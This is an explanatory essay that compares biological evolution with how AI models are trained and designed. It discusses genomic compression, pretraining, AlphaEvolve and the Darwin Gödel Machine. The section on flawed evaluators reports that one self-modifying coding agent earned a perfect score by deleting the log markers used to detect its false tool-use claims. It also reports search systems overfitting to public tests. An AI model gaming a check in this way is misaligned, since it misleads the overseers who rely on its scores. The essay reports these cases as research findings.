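3. Throw those weights away, generate a new set from the genome network, and go back to training.

After 500 rounds, Shuvaev and colleagues generated the large network once more and tested it on new images before any training. It read 94 per cent of the digits correctly. Guessing gives 10 per cent, and ordinary training of the same network reaches about 98. The large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and its genome had 1,973, a compression of 322 to 1. With a genome of only 613 numbers, or 1,038 to 1, the untrained network still got 79 per cent right. When they shuffled the generated weights among the connections, accuracy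 fell to the level of guessing. Shuffling keeps the overall spread of weights the same, so the genome had captured which neurons should connect strongly to which.

Harder tasks gave similar results. A network that sorted colour photographs into ten categories, compressed 92 to 1, started at 76 per cent accuracy, compared with 89 per cent after full training. Even networks compressed about 3,500 to 1 played the video game *BeamRider* almost as well as trained ones.

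The compressed networks started higher but did not learn faster, which goes against what Zador had expected in 2019. On the photographs, their learning curve was the ordinary curve with the beginning cut off. This is a small experiment with one kind of genome, so it hardly settles whether innate structure speeds up learning in animals. It does show that a good start and fast learning are separate, and that evolution could supply either without the other.

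The hope that compression would keep what is generally useful and drop the rest was partly fulfilled. A genome trained on digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. A genome trained on photographs helped with house numbers as much as copying all the trained weights did, while passing on 92 times fewer values. When Shuvaev and colleagues transferred only the first layer, a network given the compressed version reached 50 per cent accuracy after 3.2 passes through the data, compared with 4.8 for one given a direct copy.

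In another test, a simulated cheetah earned rewards for moving forward. Cheetahs trained without compression often tumbled along on their heads or slid on their backs, which earned about as much as running. Those with a compressed genome ran normally. When the experimenters raised gravity by 50%, these cheetahs did badly at first but adapted much faster than the others, which had to unlearn sliding because it no longer worked.

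It is less clear how far this carries over to evolution. Shuvaev and colleagues used gradient descent for both networks, and each round adjusted the genome to match weights that the large network had acquired by learning. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance, after Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who thought that parents pass on traits acquired during life. Genomes don't generally work this way. Shuvaev and colleagues call this biologically unrealistic but argue that its overall effect resembles a known process, the Baldwin effect. If animals that learn a skill quickly have more offspring, selection favours genes that make the skill easier to learn, and after many generations the skill may need no learning.

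The compression in the experiment also falls well short of 600,000 to 1. That may be partly because the networks were small. Doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label but quadruples the number of possible connections, so larger networks leave more room for compression. It is still unknown whether the rules for a whole brain would compress that far. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) applied the method to recurrent networks, whose activity feeds back into them, and the compressed versions did as well as directly trained ones. The paper also proposes replacing gradient descent on the genome with an evolutionary algorithm, which would be a better test of the biological claim.

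### Copying a model whole

AI developers can pass on what a model has learned by copying its weights. A model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, about 180 times as much as a human genome. The copy has the same knowledge and habits as the original as soon as it starts running.

This difference is central to Pope's case against the evolution analogy. The animals in one generation together perform many billions of learning steps, but most of what they learn is lost when they die. The children of someone who spent forty years becoming a good surgeon are born knowing no surgery. If a company fine-tunes a copy of a model on surgery, every copy later made from it has the training.

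Successive models don't always inherit in this way, though. Weights only work in the architecture they were trained for, so a developer who changes the architecture much usually starts again from random weights. The new model then inherits a training program, a collection of text and the developer's experience of what worked. Developers can also use distillation, in which a new model is trained to imitate an older one's outputs, which passes on behaviour but not weights. A fine-tuned copy is therefore a clear case of Lamarckian inheritance, while a model trained from random weights inherits something closer to a genome, along with a very large collection of text.

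Training also has a bottleneck, but a much wider one. In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the example of Llama 3, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. The version with 70 billion weights can store only about 0.07 bits per token. His guest, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, called what remains a "hazy recollection" of the documents. The weights can still hold a great many facts, which a genome can't do.

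### Pretraining as "crappy evolution"

Karpathy (2025) nevertheless compares pretraining with evolution in *Animals vs Ghosts*, a response to Richard Sutton. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, wants AI to learn from its own experience, as a squirrel does, without imitating human text at any stage. Karpathy replies that squirrels don't start from scratch. A zebra can run and follow its mother within a few dozen minutes of birth, which it couldn't do if it began by twitching its muscles at random, as an untrained reinforcement learning program does. He thinks that much of what looks like learning in young animals is the brain maturing, and that the rest is more like fine-tuning.

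Artificial networks also need a starting point. They get it from pretraining, which Karpathy called "our crappy evolution." Nobody is going to run evolution again, but the internet holds a vast number of documents, and a network that learns to predict them ends up with a useful set of weights.

In OpenAI's early years he worked on an agent that was supposed to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, without pretraining. An agent that presses keys at random almost never earns a reward, so it has almost nothing to learn from. Later computer-using agents start from a language model. This is good evidence for the part of the comparison about what reinforcement learning needs. A newborn animal and a pretrained model can both earn enough rewards to keep learning, while a randomly initialized network mostly can't.

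Patel objected that evolution gives us the means of acquiring knowledge, while pretraining gives a model the knowledge itself. He cited the size of the genome, which he put at three gigabytes. (That is about right at one byte per letter, but at two bits per letter the genome takes up less than one gigabyte.) Karpathy largely accepted the objection. He answered that during pretraining the network both picks up facts and develops internal procedures, including ones for learning from the text in front of it. He would like to keep the procedures and remove many of the facts, because he suspects that models rely too much on memory.

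If pretraining produces a way of learning, it is closer to evolution than Patel's objection implies. Karpathy mentioned experiments in which a network reads pairs of numbers that lie on a straight line, then gets a new first number and has to supply the second. Networks trained on this task infer the line from the pairs as they read them. Researchers who examined the weights found that the networks were doing something resembling gradient descent, although the weights didn't change. Karpathy didn't claim to know whether large language models do the same.

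The zebra shows that a genome can carry a complicated motor skill, and the digit-reading networks of Shuvaev and colleagues show on a small scale how that might work. But the zebra is weaker evidence about human minds, because newborn humans can't run and humans rely on learning more than any other species does. Human intelligence is also the kind that AI developers most want to match.

Karpathy describes language models as ghosts, made by imitating the documents people leave behind, and thinks they may be to animals what aeroplanes are to birds. Further training might make the models more like animals, or they might become less like animals over time.

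### Training as a lifetime of learning

Byrnes compares engineers to evolution because evolution produced the human learning algorithm and engineers write the ones AI uses. In this analogy, a model's training corresponds to a person's lifetime of learning, and the trained model corresponds to the way an adult thinks.

Byrnes reaches this conclusion by asking what would have to be true for AGI to arise as human intelligence did. An automatic search would have to find the AI's way of thinking and do most of the design, leaving the programmers with little idea how the result worked. The resulting AI would also have to be intelligent without the search still running, just as people can answer a hard question without further evolution. Byrnes expects at least one of these conditions to fail.

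One of his reasons is that automatic search suits some programs better than others. A computer can test an image classifier thousands of times a second, and the classifier is far too complicated to write by hand because it has to deal with every shape and colour of truck. Learning algorithms rest on a few general principles, but running one to completion can take weeks on a supercomputer. People have therefore written the learning algorithms and used them to produce the classifiers.

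The time each trial takes matters even more for a search that imitates evolution closely. Such a search could score a candidate brain only after the brain had built up its understanding of the world from nothing, which Byrnes guesses would take at least weeks or months. A project of reasonable length would then get only dozens of bits of feedback, which might be enough to adjust a few settings but not to invent a new kind of learning.

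He adds that an algorithm found inside a neural network would probably run slowly, because the network's basic operations are mostly multiplications of large tables of numbers. If the algorithm needs to sort a list, training has to build a sorting procedure out of these multiplications, and that will be much slower than ordinary sorting code.

Byrnes identified the weakest point in his own argument. Gradient descent might produce a network that already knows a great deal and can also keep extending its knowledge without further training. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, seemed to him to do this at least partly. He doubted that gradient descent would fully achieve it, because the two abilities compete. Suppose training rewards a network for answering quiz questions after it reads a biology textbook. The more biology the weights already contain, the less the network needs to learn from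 the book. This problem did not arise in evolution because a genome is too small to hold the biology, so the brain has to be good at learning.

Since then, learning within the context has turned out to matter a good deal. Patel said in 2025 that models seem most intelligent to him when they notice a mistake partway through an answer and go back, which they do with fixed weights. However, Dalla Riva (2026) proves in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* that if fixed weights give the same output for two situations whatever the surrounding text, no prompt can make the model tell them apart. This follows almost directly from the weights being fixed, and it does not rule out learning a lot from a textbook in the prompt.

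Byrnes's pairing still seems better for explaining where a model's knowledge comes from. Like a person, and unlike a genome, a model gets its facts from what it is exposed to. The pairing is worse at describing the model after training. An adult's brain keeps changing, whereas a model with fixed weights starts each new conversation in the same state unless another program saves notes for it. Byrnes compares a person whose brain had stopped updating to an amnesiac.

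### Whole models as organisms

Dalla Riva also compares training to individual development, but finds a different counterpart for evolution. In this analogy, the organism is a finished model with fixed weights, and the population is all existing models and their variants. Models reproduce when developers fine-tune them, distil them or use them as the basis for the next generation. Changes to the architecture, data mixture or later training count as mutations. Useful ideas also spread between laboratories, much as bacteria pass genes to bacteria that aren't their offspring.

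This avoids the objection that a single training run has no population. For Dalla Riva, Lewontin's three conditions have to hold among whole models instead. A model's success in use determines whether it has successors, which can inherit its weights, architecture, training recipe or dataset.

The standard mathematics of natural selection applies only under stricter conditions. A model's success must not depend too much on which other models are around, and the tasks that models compete on must not change too fast. Dalla Riva thinks these assumptions are more plausible for laboratory populations of tiny models than for commercial models, and offers the framework mainly as a source of hypotheses. In one laboratory population, selection pushed the average error down weakly but persistently.

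Even if the mathematics doesn't carry over, the pairing helps distinguish two standards that shape a language model. Pretraining rewards the model for predicting tokens, while test results and users' choices determine whether it has successors. The validity of a proof may have little effect on the probability of the next word but a large effect on whether people keep using the model. A trait can therefore become common among models even though pretraining does little to favour it.

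### What text carries

Humans inherit knowledge as well as genes. Someone born today has much the same kind of brain as someone born 60,000 years ago but can do far more with it, because other people pass on farming, arithmetic and everything else that earlier generations worked out. This knowledge isn't in the genome, so each child has to learn it again, and learns only a small part of it.

Pretraining gives a model the written results of that process. A person who read 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would read about 3 billion words in seventy years. Llama 3's training text contains roughly 11 trillion words, more than 3,500 times as many. Copying the trained weights also copies whatever the model learned from that text, so the copy doesn't need to be trained on it again.

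Pretraining does not repeat evolution, even poorly, because it starts from human text and natural selection did not. People wrote that text with brains that had already evolved, after they had learned to reason and explain themselves, and it carries their habits and biases along with their knowledge. A language model's abilities are therefore partly a product of human evolution, and the success of pretraining is little evidence that search without human text could do as well.

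The clearest example of learning without this inheritance comes from Go. DeepMind's program AlphaGo started from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero became stronger by playing against itself, without using any human games. Sutton's supporters take this as a sign that human data eventually hinders learning. Karpathy answers that Go is a simple, closed world with fixed rules, and that it's hard to see what the equivalent would be for the real world.

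In October 2025, Patel and Karpathy discussed whether models have a culture of their own. Patel brought up Pope's argument that humans took tens of thousands of years to develop a way of accumulating knowledge, while AI training already has one, since developers can train models on the same text or on each other's outputs. Pope uses this to argue about sudden jumps in ability. Karpathy answered "Yes and no," saying that models receive human culture but don't write books for other models or keep a growing store of knowledge for their own purposes.

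Some of this already happens without anyone planning it. As Dalla Riva points out, models write text that goes into the training data of later models, and code that becomes part of the systems that people and other programs use. Both knowledge and mistakes can pass from model to model this way, and a later model can't reliably distinguish sentences written by people from those written by models.

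### What each pairing allows

Several of these pairings can hold at once because they compare different things. Karpathy is mainly concerned with what a learner needs before it can learn from rewards, Byrnes with who or what designs the learning algorithm, and Dalla Riva with which models get successors. A conclusion drawn from one pairing needs separate support to apply to another.

| Pairing | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
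|---|---|---|
| Genome and a small network that generates weights (Shuvaev and colleagues) | Short rules can give a network a specific skill before it learns anything. | Evolution found its rules in the same way, or a network with a good start will learn faster. |
| Evolution and pretraining (Karpathy) | Reinforcement learning on hard tasks needs a good starting point. | Pretraining, like evolution, leaves most facts for later learning. |
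| Evolution and the work of engineers; a lifetime and a training run (Byrnes) | A model gets its knowledge from its training data, as a person does from experience. | A finished model keeps learning as an adult does. |
| Evolution and selection among whole models; growth and a training run (Dalla Riva) | Traits that lead people to reuse a model will tend to spread, if its successors inherit them. | Natural selection describes what happens to the weights during one training run. |
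| Human culture and training text | A model can start with the results of many generations of human work. | Search without human text would do as well, or models build up knowledge of their own as people do. |

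## How much of an AI system is designed

If engineers take the place of evolution, as Byrnes proposes, they still leave most of a language model undecided. They make four main choices:

- The architecture settles how many layers the network has and what arithmetic each layer does. This limits how much calculation the model can do for each token, but what it calculates depends on the weights.
- The loss function defines an error without specifying any way of avoiding it.
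- The training data determines what the network has a chance to learn. People pick the sources, filter out junk and set the proportions of code, books and web pages, but nobody could read more than a tiny fraction of the text.
- The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Engineers also decide how long it runs.

Training finds the weights, and with them the procedures that the network carries out.

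The designed part of an AI system can be very short. Karpathy's teaching program nanoGPT defines and trains a small language model with 124 million weights in about 600 lines of code, though it relies on a large library for the arithmetic. Companies write far more code, much of it to spread the work over thousands of chips, but their models also have far more weights.

Counting lines of code and weights understates the importance of the designed part. A small random change to one weight usually makes no noticeable difference, while a change to the loss function can alter everything the network learns. During fine-tuning, developers can also require a model to refuse certain requests and test whether it does, without deciding how the network recognises those requests.

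### A way of adding that nobody wrote

The AI company Anthropic has traced some of the procedures its models learned in training. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They built a more readable approximation of the network from parts called features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features affected which others in producing the answer, and checked the result by suppressing features in the original model.

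The model calculates the sum in two ways at once. One estimates the total at about 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to find that the sum ends in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the right answer.

When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from people's accounts of arithmetic, while the two routes developed separately during training because they gave correct answers.

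Nobody at Anthropic chose the two routes the network uses to add. The engineers chose layers that multiply and add, the training text contained sums, and the loss penalised wrong predictions. A programmer who wanted a machine to add two such numbers would use the processor's addition instruction, which takes a single step, while the network does billions of operations.

Erden and Faltings (2025) argue in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* that learned structure of this kind is impossible to engineer in the usual sense. Designers can't validate it piece by piece, add what they already know, or take a learned part out and use it in an ordinary program. Engineers can usually add a part to a machine without damaging unrelated parts, but training a network only on a second task can destroy its ability to do the first, because the same weights serve many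 tasks.

The addition example shows that "incomprehensible", their word for learned structure, is too strong. Still, Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. People can now understand some of the structure that training produces, but they are far from being able to design it themselves.

### What foresight adds to selection

An engineer who can predict the effects of a change can change several parts together. Natural selection has trouble with this when the parts are useless on their own. Suppose a trait needs five gene variants, and each is present in a tenth of the population. If they occur independently, only one animal in 100,000 has all five, and sexual reproduction breaks up the set in its offspring. Complex traits therefore tend to build up one useful step at a time, with each new variant adding to what most of the population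 already has. (A variant can start to spread while the one it depends on is still uncommon, but more slowly.)

The transformer, the architecture behind most language models, needed a coordinated change of this sort. Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time, so word order was built into the way they worked. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017) replaced this with a method that processes all the words at once and by itself takes little account of their order, so it also added a signal marking each word's position. Replacing the old method without adding the signal would have made translation much worse, and the old method had little need for the signal.

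Foresight also lets people accept a temporary loss. For much of the 1990s and 2000s, other methods did better than neural networks on many tasks. Some researchers kept working on neural networks because they expected them to improve with more data and faster computers. Natural selection tends to eliminate a variant that does worse now, even if its descendants would have done better. Random drift can carry a small population through a worse state to a better one.

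Engineers can also borrow from designs with a different history. Researchers took the transformer from translation and used it on images and protein structures within a few years. Bats can't get feathers from birds, because the two don't interbreed and genes rarely pass between animal species in other ways, though they do between species of bacteria.

All of this depends on how well the designer can predict what will happen. In AI research, the prediction is often poor.

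### Trial and error in AI research

Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, gave a well-known example in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). An activation function is a simple step that a network applies between multiplications by weights, such as replacing every negative number with zero. Shazeer tried several alternatives in which one set of values multiplies another, keeping the number of weights about the same, and several lowered the loss. He offered no explanation, and wrote that "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence". Meta later used one of these alternatives in its Llama models.

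The remark jokingly describes a real procedure. Shazeer kept what scored well without knowing why it did, much as a pigeon breeder keeps a fast bird. Unlike the breeder, he had some reason to try the candidates he did, because networks with multiplied values had already worked elsewhere. He could also make as many versions as he wanted without waiting for a new generation.

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton argued that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods of search and learning overtook it in the long run as computers got cheaper. In chess, a program that relied on deep search defeated the world champion in 1997, which disappointed researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Sutton described a similar pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision. The lesson is bitter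 because the researchers' knowledge of their subject seemed to matter less than the amount of computation.

Sutton's argument describes a historical shift from the part of an AI system that people choose towards the part found by search or learning. It is weaker as a general law, because his examples come from fields where a computer can easily score an attempt or has a lot of data to learn from. The roboticist Rodney Brooks also objected, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that people had built important structure into the successful image networks. For example, these networks apply the same detector at every position in a photograph, so they don't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner.

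Design is still necessary under Sutton's lesson too, since somebody had to invent the methods of search and learning. The lesson is mostly about what to design. This fits Byrnes's picture, in which people write the learning algorithm and leave the knowledge to training.

### AlphaEvolve

Researchers have now handed part of this trial and error to language models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system that improves computer programs in a loop. A person first has to supply a description of the problem and a starting program, which *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes as typically naive. The person usually also supplies an evaluator, a program that scores any proposed solution. The loop then runs as follows:

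1. Propose. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them into a prompt, and language models write altered versions. Google DeepMind used a fast model, Gemini Flash, to get many ideas and a stronger one, Gemini Pro, to get better ones.
2. Test. The evaluator runs each new program and scores it. This is often the slowest step. *ThetaEvolve* (2025) mentions a limit of 1,000 seconds per test in one set of AlphaEvolve experiments.
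3. Keep. A database stores the new programs with their scores. It ranks them by measures such as score and diversity, deletes some when it is full, and supplies the examples for the next prompt.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the evaluator to a fitness function and the language model's edits to mutations. This process is closer to selective breeding, because a person decides what counts as success. The mutations are also unusual because they come from a model trained on a great deal of human code. The model can rewrite several parts of a program at once or bring in an idea from another field.

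In an example from Google DeepMind, AlphaEvolve improved a program that searches for ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers). Over 15 mutations, it changed the program's optimiser, starting weights and loss function, among other things. The program then found a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs.

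The company also tried the system on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known solution in roughly 75 per cent of cases and improved on it in 20 per cent. One improvement was on the problem of how many equal spheres can touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions, for which AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593. A scheduling rule it discovered recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's computing resources. AlphaEvolve also made one part of the training of Gemini 23 per cent faster, which reduced the total training time of the models it runs on by 1 per cent.

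These are Google DeepMind's own figures. Other groups have built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open one and reports that it matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

Specifying the goal can be harder than the loop suggests. Google DeepMind set up most of its mathematical experiments in hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* describes experts who spent many months finding the hidden constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They understood many details of what they wanted only after they saw early results.

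The best score also doesn't show what the search contributed. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 121 runs of four open systems of this kind, not including AlphaEvolve. Each run consisted of 100 rounds on one of 16 tasks in mathematics or competitive programming. The most common kind of edit adjusted numbers already in the program. Edits that changed the program's structure were less common but more likely to raise the score. About 30 per cent of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted from the same lineage, typically about five rounds before.

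Pelleriti and colleagues also took programs from partway through the mathematical runs and used an ordinary tuning method to try 24 settings of the numbers in each program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the full run. On one geometry problem, the tuned program scored 0.886, while the full run had reached 0.521.

Much of the late progress in these systems therefore came from tuning, which needs no foresight. Language models can make coordinated changes, but a search won't necessarily use that ability often. The repeated lines suggest that showing the model what its lineage has already discarded would be an easy improvement, and Pelleriti and colleagues recommend it.

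### The Darwin Gödel Machine

A similar loop can work on the program that makes the proposals. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds on the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

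They worked with coding agents. A coding agent is a language model together with ordinary code that lets it run commands, open files and edit them. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round has four steps:

1. Choose a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero.
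2. Propose a change. The parent analyses the logs of its own test results, suggests a new feature and writes that feature into its own code, which produces a new agent.
3. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, test it on 50 more, and give the most promising agents a further 140. (These are the numbers for the main experiment.)
4. Keep every agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

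After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of software repair problems, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The new agents could view a file by line numbers and replace short pieces of text without rewriting the whole file. They also made several attempts at a task and used another model to choose the best.

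Those changes helped other language models too. Zhang and colleagues had used Claude 3.5 Sonnet during the SWE-bench search. When they switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 19.0 per cent with the first agent to 59.5 per cent with the best one. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it rose from 23.0 to 33.0 per cent. At least part of the improvement therefore came from the tools and working methods and did not depend on one particular model.

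Two comparisons tested the loop itself. In one, only the first agent made changes, never the improved ones. Progress was good early on but soon tapered off. The other had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, and a bad change made later progress harder.

The archive also allowed for temporary losses. The ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent included two that scored below their parents, in rounds 4 and 56. An engineer accepts a loss because he expects it to lead to something better. Zhang and colleagues' procedure needs no such expectation, because it keeps nearly every agent and later rounds show which branches were worth keeping. Natural selection can't do this, since an animal that dies without offspring can't breed in a later generation.

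Only part of the system is self-improving. The language models were frozen, so all the learning in their weights took place before the experiment. Zhang and colleagues also fixed the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and they took the tests from existing benchmarks.

Later systems change some of these fixed parts. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the productivity of an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions others, including Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making modifications can itself be modified.

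### How much research AI systems lead

Unlike a benchmark, most AI research requires somebody to decide which questions are worth asking. In September 2026, Anthropic tried to measure its models' share of this work and reported that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

The rise is large, but the measure has serious limits. Humans supervised the work that Claude led, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The percentage also depends on how the company divides research into pieces and on what it counts as leading a piece of work rather than helping with it. It doesn't show how much faster the research went, because leading a quarter of the work might save a lot of time or very little, depending on whether people were waiting for that quarter.

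There is little evidence from outside the AI companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says in *When AI Builds AI* that information about automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from surveys of the kind Anthropic had used.

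Public benchmarks measure narrower abilities. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had nearly saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing results is a useful research skill, but it doesn't require the model to choose the question or design the experiment.

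### A model of three kinds of adaptation

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, use a mathematical model to study how much learning and deliberate search could speed up adaptation. To illustrate the model, suppose a plant can produce some seeds that grow only in wet years and others that grow only in dry years. The fraction of wet-year seeds is f, and a year is wet with probability p. Seeds suited to that year's weather each leave the same number of offspring, and the others leave none.

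In the long run, a lineage does best when f, the fraction of its seeds suited to wet years, equals p, the fraction of years that are wet. If 80 per cent of years are wet, a lineage that produces only wet-year seeds will still die out in the first dry year. Over four wet years and one dry one, a lineage with f = 0.8 keeps 0.8⁴ × 0.2 of its seed potential, or about 0.082. A lineage with f = 0.5 keeps 0.5⁵, or about 0.031, so the first lineage ends up about 2.6 times as large.

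Lo and Zhao call the average loss per generation growth regret:

R = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is also the formula for the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the environment's probabilities and the lineage's. KL divergence is a standard measure of how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another. With p = 0.8 and f = 0.5, the two terms are 0.376 and −0.183, so growth regret is about 0.19 per generation. The better-matched lineage therefore grows about 21 per cent more in a typical generation, which compounds to the factor of 2.6 over five generations.

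Now suppose the climate changes, so that a new value of f becomes best. A small part of the population already has this value, and the rest still has the old one. Lo and Zhao compare three ways for the population to adapt:

- In Darwinian adaptation, no lineage changes its behaviour. The population improves only as the well-adapted lineage outgrows the other.
- In Lamarckian adaptation, the badly adapted lineage also learns. It closes a fraction λ of the remaining gap in every generation and passes on the improvement.
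- In agent-directed adaptation, the badly adapted lineage also produces several variants of itself, each of which closes a random part of the gap. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as before. The agent decides how many variants to make.

Let Δ be the growth regret of the old behaviour in the new environment. Over the long run, regret shrinks exponentially at a rate of 2Δ in the Darwinian case and −2 ln(1 − λ) in the Lamarckian case. Search adds a further amount, which rises with the number of variants. Agent-directed adaptation is therefore fastest, followed by Lamarckian and then Darwinian, provided that:

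λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

For a change from 0.5 to 0.8, Δ is about 0.19, so learning has to close more than about 18 per cent of the gap in each generation. In one of Lo and Zhao's simulations, the best value moved from 0.4 to 0.6, and one individual in 10,000 started with the new behaviour. Cutting regret to 1 per cent of its initial level took about 145 generations with selection alone, 22 when learning closed a tenth of the gap each generation, and 6.2 when the agent also tried one variant. With ten variants it took 3.9, so most of the gain came from the first few.

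The condition on λ matters because slow learning can delay the population's adaptation. When learning closed only 1 per cent of the gap per generation, the Lamarckian population needed 223 generations, more than the Darwinian population did. The slow learners improved enough to avoid being replaced by the well-adapted lineage, but were still far from the best behaviour.

An agent that cares only about speed should make as many variants as it can. Lo and Zhao give the example of OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, for which the company ran about 10,000 agents at once. An agent that must also account for the resources each variant uses should stop sooner, and it should search less on harder problems because each attempt achieves less there.

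Lo and Zhao did not fit their theoretical model to data from organisms or AI systems. Their simulations follow the model's rules, so they illustrate the results without testing them. The ranking also depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Learning and search always move towards the best behaviour, which tends to make them faster, while Darwinian adaptation has no mutation and so can't produce anything new. The model also measures time in generations, which may take minutes for one system and decades for another.

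### When the evaluator has the wrong target

Lo and Zhao's most useful result for AI applies when the evaluator is wrong. If search and learning aim at the wrong value of f, the agent approaches it exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one, and more variants make it arrive sooner. Its measured score keeps improving, but its true growth regret settles at a level above zero that more search can't reduce.

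The harm depends on the size of the mistake. In the seed example, the lineage starts at 0.5 and the right value is 0.8. If the evaluator aims at 0.6, true regret falls from 0.19 to 0.09 and stays there, so the flawed evaluator still helps the agent. If the evaluator aims at 0.4, true regret rises to 0.33 while the score improves, so someone who sees only the score can't tell this case from the first.

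Zhang and colleagues used the Darwin Gödel Machine in an experiment to reduce how often coding agents falsely claim to have used a tool. The test was flawed because it relied on markers in the agents' logs to detect false claims. Lo and Zhao recount that one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers.

Pelleriti and colleagues found a less dramatic version in programming contests, where a search could use its score on public tests but not on the private ones used for judging. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems examined, meaning that they improved on the public tests without a matching improvement on the private ones. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests while another lost 1,610, even though its public score had risen. These results show that the problem occurs in practice, though they don't test Lo and Zhao's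 equations.

In Lo and Zhao's model, natural selection eventually corrects for an evaluator's wrong target. The lineage with the right behaviour leaves more descendants whatever the evaluator's scores, so it takes over. This can take a long time, especially when the wrong target is close to the right one and the difference in growth is small. If the evaluator aims at 0.6 and one plant in 10,000 has the right behaviour, the better lineage needs roughly a hundred generations to make up half the population. The correction also works only if such a lineage exists and real success determines how many descendants it leaves. In AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, test scores guide the choice of parents, so an error in the test goes uncorrected unless a person notices it.

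## Constraints and habits left over from the past

The starting point of a search affects its result. Baggage is a trait that a system has because of its history, not because it serves its present task. It persists because earlier steps limit later ones, which is called path dependence. Engineers seldom discard an entire design, but they can discard one and start again, so many people expect engineered minds to carry less baggage than brains do.

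### Building with what is already there

The French biologist François Jacob gave the best-known account of how the past constrains evolution in *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977). Jacob thought natural selection was much more like a tinkerer than an engineer. An engineer works from a plan and gets the materials and tools it requires, while a tinkerer has no particular product in mind and makes something useful out of whatever is lying around. One of his examples was the lung, which began in fish that lived in stagnant water and swallowed air. Their gullets absorbed a little oxygen, so a larger gullet wall was an advantage, and over many generations part of the gut became a lung.

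Each version of an evolving animal's body has to work immediately, because the animal must survive in it. The body also has to grow from an embryo, and a mutation that alters an early stage of growth tends to disrupt everything that builds on that stage.

The recurrent laryngeal nerve, which carries signals from the brain to the voice box, is a standard example of an inherited constraint. On the left side it runs down the neck into the chest, loops under the aorta and climbs back up. In a giraffe the detour adds roughly four metres. In fish, the corresponding nerve goes straight to the gills, passing behind one of the arteries there. As necks grew longer and the heart moved away from the head, the artery pulled the nerve along. Each extra millimetre of nerve did very little harm, whereas moving the nerve to the other side of the artery would have meant rearranging the embryo.

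The right laryngeal nerve takes the direct route to the larynx in fewer than one person in a hundred, and it works normally in those people. But this happens only when an artery has developed in an unusual place, which has no benefit and sometimes makes swallowing difficult because the artery presses on the gullet.

The vertebrate retina is a more doubtful case. Its light-detecting cells point away from the light, and the nerve fibres run in front of them. The fibres leave through a hole in the retina, which gives each eye a blind spot. An octopus's retina is the other way round and has no blind spot. The vertebrate arrangement does have advantages, though biologists long treated it as a plain mistake. It keeps the light-detecting cells next to a layer that recycles their pigment, and Baden and Nilsson argued in 2022 that it saves space in small eyes. It may have arisen by accident and acquired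 these uses later.

Jacob described the human brain as a product of tinkering too. He compared adding a large new cortex to older emotional structures to fitting a jet engine to a horse cart. Neuroscientists have since dropped the idea that evolution added new layers on top of unchanged old ones, because all vertebrates share the same main brain divisions and every division has kept changing. They still agree that the human brain evolved through changes to earlier brains.

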